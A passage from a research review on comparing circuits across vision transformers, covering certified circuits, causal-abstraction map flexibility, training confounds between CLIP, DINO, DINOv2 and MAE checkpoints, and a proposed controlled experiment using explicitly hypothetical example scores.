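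A negative result like this is only convincing if the test can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue means "copy the word that followed earlier" and the other means "ignore the text and give the memorised answer". Removing parts of the models showed that the two rules used different components in six of them, and in these six the circuit tests also found a difference in both structure and function. However, the tests couldn't have detected very small effects in the copying task, and they didn't cover features inside a head or MLP.

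Whether two circuits appear equally good also depends on how strictly they are tested. If a circuit includes an edge from a head, a lenient test keeps all of that head's outgoing edges working, while a strict test, like the one Vi-CD uses, keeps only the edges in the circuit. The lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Two published circuits with the same faithfulness may therefore differ in quality.

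All of this took place within single models, where a circuit found under one condition can be run directly under another. Running CLIP's edges in DINO requires first matching the two models' components, so a failed transfer between models could come from errors in the matching.

### A guarantee of stability

Another response is to keep only the parts that repeated searches consistently find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that works with any discovery method. It randomly deletes images from the set that defines a class, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the circuit if its estimated chance of selection is above a threshold τ, and stays out if its estimated chance of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the part out.

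With 99.9 per cent confidence, a decision to include or exclude a part then stays the same after any r changes to the image set, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image. If p is the probability of deleting each image,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The main vision experiments used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one image. Larger image sets allow more deletion, so the guarantee can cover changes to more images. Anani and colleagues reached r = 59 in some tests.

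In the convolutional network ResNet-101, certified circuits used about 34 per cent of the neurons and were 95 per cent accurate, while ordinary circuits used 70 per cent and were 83 per cent accurate. The experiments also included a ViT-B/16. Certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones when the search was repeated on unusual images of the same classes. This would make comparisons between models easier, because it raises the most agreement one could expect between their circuits.

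The full ResNet-101 was only 78 per cent accurate on the same images, and on a set of difficult photographs it scored 7 per cent while the certified circuits scored 94 per cent. These figures don't show that the circuits can tell classes apart, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. One that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A circuit that does so much better than its model may have lost the evidence for other classes, and testing it on images of other classes would show whether it has.

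Stability also doesn't solve the problem of multiple circuits. If the search keeps the first dog head in half of the runs and the second in the other half, each gets 50 per cent of the votes, and the method leaves out both, although the model needs one of them. A search that always tests the heads in the same order would certify one head without showing that the other works just as well.

### Same behaviour, different computation

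The opposite also occurs, at least in language models. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), cited by Makou and colleagues, found that these models can produce similar-looking repetition through qualitatively different internal computations.

Other comparisons of language models have found circuits that match only partly. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that carries information in a running state instead of using attention. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that most features were similar. Both architectures also had analogous circuits for induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. But Mamba writes the information about a word into its state at the next word's position, and transformers don't. Whether the two induction circuits count as the same depends on how detailed the comparison is.

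Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks of different architectures on a family of mathematical operations. The networks consistently learned one general algorithm, but the researchers describe the evidence for universality as mixed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) helps explain how such results can look both similar and different. It defines an interpretation of a circuit as a simpler causal model that responds to interventions in the same way. By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself. Any two models that give the same answers therefore count as the same if the interpretation is coarse enough, but almost any two circuits differ once it includes enough detail.

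### Can any algorithm fit any network?

DAS, which Lepori and colleagues used for the same-different tasks, seems to avoid the problem of matching edges. But it relies on a learned map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the test is almost uninformative unless this map is restricted.

By their theorem, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, there is always a map that makes the two agree perfectly, under a few more assumptions. There must be a countable number of possible inputs, and no two inputs may give the same activations in any layer. Every answer must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the theorem holds because each input gives different activations, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate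 the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the reverse map can pick an activation that leads the rest of the network to the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors show the same relation. This task has the same structure as Lepori and colleagues' relational match-to-sample task. They measured how often the network gave the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap. With the most flexible maps, this score was above 80 per cent even in a network with random weights. In a language task about who receives an object, it reached 100 per cent in untrained models.

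The choice of map also affected which layers seemed to contain the variables. With rotations, which DAS normally uses, the trained network's score fell sharply in the third layer, as if the results for each pair had disappeared. With flexible maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. Lepori and colleagues found that swaps of shape and colour in CLIP stopped working from layer 5 onwards. A more flexible map might have made them work there too, but it would then be unclear whether the colour information came from CLIP or from the map itself.

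One reply is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs. The language maps that Sutter and colleagues tested worked on new examples with familiar names but scored low on names that hadn't appeared in training, so an ordinary test set isn't enough. For the same-different tasks, a stricter test would keep some colours and shapes out of DAS training.

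Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language task, their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, which makes them look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant features linearly, but admit that they can't formally justify this preference. *Parasite Features* (2026) weakens the case for linear maps by showing that some can link causally unrelated features. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject can seem to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restricted, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

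Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old philosophical argument that almost anything can count as running almost any program if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed. They keep the basic test that intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The difficulty is deciding which translations to allow.

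One of their examples shows how hard this is. A circuit computes whether one pair of inputs matches (b₁) and whether a second pair matches (b₂), then answers yes if b₁ = b₂. Another system computes b₁ and the final answer c directly from the inputs, without a separate step for b₂. But b₂ is true exactly when b₁ = c, so a researcher can define a variable from b₁ and c and call it "the second pair matches". Described using this variable, the second system behaves just like the first, even under intervention.

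Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best settled by generalisation and prediction. An alignment should help people predict what the network will do in cases that weren't used to find the alignment. For ViTs, this is a reason to run the same type of map on every model, including an untrained one, and compare the scores on new objects. If CLIP scored 95 per cent and an untrained ViT 90, the map would account for most of CLIP's score.

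### A ladder of sameness

"The same circuit" can therefore mean several things, which need different evidence.

| What is the same | Test | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both models give the same answers, including on unusual images | Everything inside the models |
| Features | Matched units respond to the same things on images not used for matching | How each model builds and uses the features |
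| Wiring | Matched edges overlap more than chance and unrelated tasks predict, and nearly as much as repeated runs | What information the edges carry |
| Intermediate variables | Swapping a variable changes both models' answers as one procedure predicts | Where the models store the variable, and in what form |
| Effects of interventions | An edit found in one model works in the other after translation | Behaviour on inputs outside the test |

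The steps don't always come in this order. CLIP and DINOv2 share intermediate variables in the same-different tasks but compute them at different depths, and nobody has shown that their wiring matches. Universal Circuits gives evidence of shared features in several layers, but leaves open whether those features have the same connections.

The last test is the most demanding, and the same-different tasks would suit it well. Lepori and colleagues found directions for "same" and "different" separately in each model. A researcher could instead train a linear map from CLIP's layer 5 to DINOv2's layer 8 on ordinary photographs, use it to translate CLIP's "different" direction, and add the result to one of two matching pairs in DINOv2. If this changed DINOv2's answer from "same" to "different", and translated random directions of the same length did not, it would be evidence that DINOv2 has an equivalent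 direction, because the map was never trained on the task. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the map might lose the direction even if DINOv2 has an equivalent one.

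## Separating the objective from data, size and recipe

Lepori and colleagues offer the amount of data as an explanation, while Li and colleagues offer the objective. Both explanations rest on public checkpoints, which differ in objective, images and training recipe at once. Deciding between them would require models that differ in one respect at a time, with several training runs of each.

### What differs between public checkpoints

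The table lists the settings for the models that circuit studies use most. Parameter counts are for the image encoder, first in the Base version and then in the largest.

| Model | Objective | Training images | Parameters (millions) | Patch width, Base | Registers | Distilled from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Predict labels | 14 million, then 1.3 million | 86; 632 | 16 or 32 | None | No |
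| CLIP | Match captions | 400 million | 86; 307 | 16 or 32 | None | No |
| SigLIP | Match captions | Billions | 86; 400 | 16 | None | No |
| DINO | Match views of an image | 1.28 million | 86 | 8 or 16 | None | No |
| DINOv2 | Match views and hidden patches | 142 million | 86; 1,100 | 14 | None or four | Yes, except the largest |
| MAE | Reconstruct pixels | 1.28 million | 86; 632 | 16 | None | No |

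DINO and MAE come closest to a fair comparison because both learned from ImageNet without labels, but they trained for very different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues count 300 passes through ImageNet for DINO, or 384 million images shown. Englert and Dubbelman's *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) lists 499,000 updates of 4,096 images each for MAE, or about 2 billion images shown, and about the same total for the largest DINOv2 model. "More data" can therefore mean more distinct images or more training on the same ones, and DINOv2 exceeds MAE only in the number of distinct images.

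DINO and DINOv2 have related objectives, but much else changed between them. Oquab and colleagues selected DINOv2's images from 1.2 billion web images by their similarity to curated datasets, including ImageNet. They also added a loss that spreads the image vectors apart and a short final training phase on 518-pixel images. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) adds DINO and a supervised ViT to a comparison of CLIP, MAE and DINOv2. It concludes that the amount of data and the recipe matter as well as the type of objective, but that these checkpoints aren't enough to separate the effects.

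Distillation makes the Base versions especially hard to compare. Of the Base models in the table, only DINOv2-B was distilled from a larger teacher. If DINOv2-B has a circuit that DINO lacks, that circuit may have formed only because the teacher was large.

The names used for models and sizes can also be misleading. In Mason and colleagues' rotation study, "CLIP" refers to OpenCLIP, which was trained on the 2 billion image–text pairs of LAION-2B, and the "Huge" size also includes DINOv2's Giant model.

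### Models trained on the same images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained DINOv2-style, MAE and CLIP models on the same 2 billion web images. The DINOv2-style and CLIP models come in five matching sizes, from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They saw the same number of images at the same resolution, but CLIP also received the captions.

However, each method kept its own training recipe. CLIP used batches of 32,768 images and the DINOv2-style models used batches of 3,072, so 2 billion images gave CLIP about 61,000 weight updates and the others about 651,000. The models also differ in shape as well as size. The model with 1 billion parameters has 40 layers, while the one with 2 billion has 24 wider ones. If a circuit appears at a different depth in the larger model, the number of layers could be the reason.

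On questions about charts and writing, Fan and colleagues' DINOv2-style model with 2 billion parameters scored 26.8 and the matching CLIP model 36.1. When they trained the DINOv2-style model, still without captions, on only the 1.3 per cent of images that contain charts, tables or documents, its score rose to 40.4. DINOv2's training images, as well as its objective, could therefore explain why it relied less than OpenCLIP on features for text in Ding and colleagues' icon circuits.

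Liu and colleagues' CLIP and DINO models are more convenient for circuit research because both are ViT-B/16. Both were trained for 20 epochs on the same 10 million images, with the same optimiser and learning rate. Linear classifiers trained on their features reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 per cent for DINO, so a difference between their circuits would be hard to attribute simply to one model being better. The models still differ on finer distinctions, and CLIP is 20.6 points better at telling car models apart. Each model was also trained only once, and the shared learning rate may suit one objective better than the other.

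Englert and Dubbelman compared more objectives, but none that use captions or labels. They trained ViT-B/16 encoders on frames from the same videos for 80,000 updates. A DINOv2-style model reached 62.2 per cent on ImageNet, and MAE reached 42.7. On a test of how far a camera had rotated between frames, MAE scored 86.2 per cent and the DINOv2-style model 45.2. The objective affects what a model learns even when the images and the encoder are the same, though the size of the gap may depend on the short schedule. In its original paper, MAE was still improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, so stopping early probably hurts it more than the DINOv2-style model.

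All three studies measured performance or compared image vectors, and none looked for circuits. The circuit studies that name their models use the older public checkpoints instead.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

One public collection of models shows how much training runs with the same objective can differ. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten ViT-S/16 models on ImageNet, seven with labels and three with SimCLR, which rewards similar outputs for two views of the same image. They also made 240 fine-tuned versions.

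Five of the supervised models differ only in their random seed, and their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 69.0 to 71.4 per cent. A two-point difference between two checkpoints trained with different objectives could therefore come from the seed alone.

Three seeds appear in both groups, and Falk and colleagues report that seeds that did well with labels also did well with SimCLR. This is weak evidence because the worst-performing of the three seeds also had the smallest batch size in both groups.

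Falk and colleagues also used Git Re-Basin to combine models from different pretraining runs. The method reorders one network's neurons to line them up with another's so that their weights can be averaged. The combined models' accuracy on a 100-class task never exceeded 1 per cent, which is chance level. The test averaged all the runs at once, which is harder than matching two, but the failure is a reason not to assume that each neuron has a counterpart in another run.

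Language models show a similar problem with attention heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares repeated training runs of the small model Pythia-14M, looking at heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerge at about the same point in training in each run, but in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A comparison of ViTs should therefore search all layers for heads that perform a given function. Bali and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat a circuit from one training run as the definitive account of a domain, because it may not appear in another run.

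Falk and colleagues' five supervised models would allow an easy first measurement of how much ViT circuits vary between seeds, though the researchers didn't look for circuits themselves. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) introduces further collections of ViTs, which also vary in their training settings, and uses them to predict a model's properties from its weights.

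### Prisma's tools and missing dictionaries

Prisma already provides much of the software for a larger comparison. Besides its common interface, it supports patching, automatic searches for circuit edges, and training of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders.

Prisma's ready-made dictionaries cover few objectives. Joseph and colleagues list image SAEs for CLIP and DINO and transcoders for CLIP alone, but nothing for MAE, SigLIP or a full-size supervised ViT. Prisma also includes supervised ViTs with one to four layers, but the best of them classifies only 33 per cent of ImageNet images correctly.

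The CLIP and DINO dictionaries aren't closely matched either. In layer 8, CLIP's SAE explains 98 per cent of the variance with about 1,570 active features per token, while DINO's explains 90 per cent with 530. A feature could be missing from DINO's dictionary because of the poorer reconstruction.

Joseph and colleagues also report how well a model's classification loss is preserved when an SAE's output replaces the real activations. They measure this on a range from the intact model's loss to its loss with the activations set to zero. For CLIP, this range is only 6.76 to 6.91, probably because the calculation uses similarity scores without CLIP's learned scale. For DINO, it is about 1.89 to 7.13. A 0.01 increase in loss is therefore about 7 per cent of the range for CLIP but only 0.2 per cent for DINO. Comparing objectives requires an output with the same scale in every model.

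### A grid of 48 models

Suppose researchers trained one ViT for each combination of four objectives (labels, CLIP, DINO and MAE), two datasets, two sizes and three seeds. They would have 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 models.

The full grid is better than changing one factor at a time because the factors can affect each other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT-L did worse than ViT-B when both were trained on ImageNet alone, and that the full benefit of larger models appeared only with 303 million images. Fan and colleagues' DINOv2-style models likewise improved with size when trained on web images, but not when trained on ImageNet.

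The larger dataset could be 10 million web images with captions, and the smaller one a random 1 million of them, so that both contain the same kind of image but differ in variety. Each model would train for 20 passes over the larger set or 200 over the smaller, so all would process 200 million images, counting repeats. Supervised models also need labels, which web images lack. Labels taken from nouns in the captions would be noisy, but the supervised models and CLIP would then be trained with information from the same text.

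ViT-S and ViT-B are suitable sizes because both have 12 layers. All models would use 16-pixel patches, with no registers and no distillation from a larger model. Each would average its final patch tokens to get the image vector, so training with labels, CLIP or DINO would act on the same tokens that MAE trains. The same kind of linear classifier could then use those tokens as input in every model.

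Using the same recipe for every objective would make the comparison unfair if that recipe suited one objective best. The researchers could instead choose a learning rate for each objective, using the same number of trial runs for each. If they also saved checkpoints during training, they could compare models at equal accuracy as well as at the end.

For the circuits, the researchers would give every layer a dictionary with the same number of features. They would then adjust how many features are active until each dictionary explains, say, 90 per cent of the variance. If MAE needed twice as many active features as CLIP to reach this level, they would report that difference as a result.

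Researchers should also train each sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice, with different seeds, to see which features depend on the seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their training seed. In SAEs with 512 features, 91.8 per cent of the features had a match in the other SAE, but in those with 32,768 features, only 54.5 per cent did.

Two controls would show how much training contributes to the findings. The first is to apply the same method to untrained copies of the models, which shows what it finds in random weights. The second is to train models with different objectives from the same random weights, and to repeat a few of those runs with the images in a new order. If a head with a given function tends to appear in the same place across these runs, the starting weights help determine its position.

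Finally, the researchers should write down their measure, main comparison and expected result before looking at the circuits. Chen and colleagues explained their wiring patterns only after seeing them.

### Comparing objectives with seeds

To test for two-stage processing, the researchers could use the same-different tasks and Lepori and colleagues' head scores, which run from 0 (local) to 1 (global). For each model, they could split the layers at every possible point and subtract the average score before the split from the average after it. The largest difference would be the model's stage score, which can capture a shift from local to global at any depth. Because it is the largest of several differences, an untrained model may also score above zero.

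The table shows invented stage scores for ViT-B models trained on 10 million images.

| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| DINO | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Labels | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Within an objective, the scores have a standard deviation s of about 0.04. If the objective made no difference, the averages of n = 3 seeds would still vary slightly, with an expected variance of s²/n = 0.0005. Their actual variance is 0.0196. The ratio is

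F = 0.0196 / 0.0005 ≈ 37

when calculated without rounding. A ratio near 1 would mean that the objectives differ no more than the seeds do, so 37 is strong evidence that the objective matters here.

It doesn't follow that every pair of objectives differs. The standard error of the gap between two averages is

√(2s²/n) ≈ 0.03

The gap of 0.34 between CLIP and MAE is more than ten times the error, but the gap of 0.02 between DINO and the supervised models is smaller than the error. Comparing only the second DINO model with the third supervised one would reverse their order. With three seeds and this much variation, gaps below about 0.07 are hard to distinguish from chance.

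The sample size in this analysis is 48, the number of models. Testing 10,000 images on one CLIP model and one MAE model would measure those two models very precisely but give no information about how another training run would turn out.

### Does scale or the objective produce the two stages?

Here the researchers need to compare the effect of more images across objectives. These invented averages show three possible results:

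| Result | CLIP, 1 million | CLIP, 10 million | MAE, 1 million | MAE, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Result A would favour Lepori and colleagues' explanation, because more varied images produce the stages with either objective. Result B would favour the objective. In result C, more images help only with CLIP, so the two explanations are both partly right. The size of this combined effect is

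(0.60 − 0.30) − (0.25 − 0.25) = 0.30

and its standard error, with the same variation between seeds as before, is about 0.05. Comparing ViT-S with ViT-B would show whether the size of the model matters too.

The researchers should calculate the stage score before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could itself create the stages. They should then fine-tune all the models in the same way and repeat the interventions. If more images raised the stage score but didn't make it easier to swap an object's colour or to change the answer by adding "different", the extra images would have changed the attention pattern but not necessarily the procedure.

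If none of the models showed stages, the result would be inconclusive, because ten million images may be too few for stages to appear. Lepori and colleagues found clear stages in models pretrained on at least 142 million images, but only loose ones in the supervised model, which was pretrained on 14.2 million.

Fan and colleagues' models would be a useful supplement because they include an MAE trained on 2 billion images. If this MAE processed objects in two stages, that would show that MAE's objective doesn't prevent two-stage processing. The model's size could still be why the stages appeared, since even the smallest of these models has about 12 times as many parameters as ViT-B. If only the DINOv2-style model trained on the same images used two stages, the amount of data alone couldn't explain the difference.

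### Cost and a smaller grid

Liu and colleagues trained on four A100 GPUs for three days, or 288 GPU-hours. Englert and Dubbelman needed 144 to 224 GPU-hours per run on the faster H100. At 144 to 288 GPU-hours each, 48 models would take roughly 7,000 to 14,000 GPU-hours, and somewhat less because half of them are small. Englert and Dubbelman put the training of the largest DINOv2 model at 22,016 GPU-hours on A100s. The whole grid could therefore take fewer GPU-hours than that one model, though extra runs to choose the learning rates would add to the total.

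The analysis may be the larger share of the work. Training two dictionaries for each of 12 layers in 48 models would produce 1,152 dictionaries. Kim and colleagues labelled about 2,200 features per model by hand, and at that rate all 48 models would need more than 100,000 labels. Attention scores and activation swaps need no feature labels, so it makes sense to begin with them and train dictionaries only for the models that differ.

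A smaller version could compare DINO with MAE on both datasets, using only ViT-B and three seeds. Training these 12 models would take about 1,700 to 3,500 GPU-hours and require no captions or labels. The comparison could show whether more images produce the stages with only one of the two objectives, which is the main point of dispute. It couldn't show whether captions help or whether the result depends on model size.

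Before training anything, the researchers could calculate the stage score for Falk and colleagues' five supervised models. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.12 instead of 0.04, they would need nine times as many seeds for the same precision. Testing two objectives with many seeds each would then be better than testing four with three seeds each.
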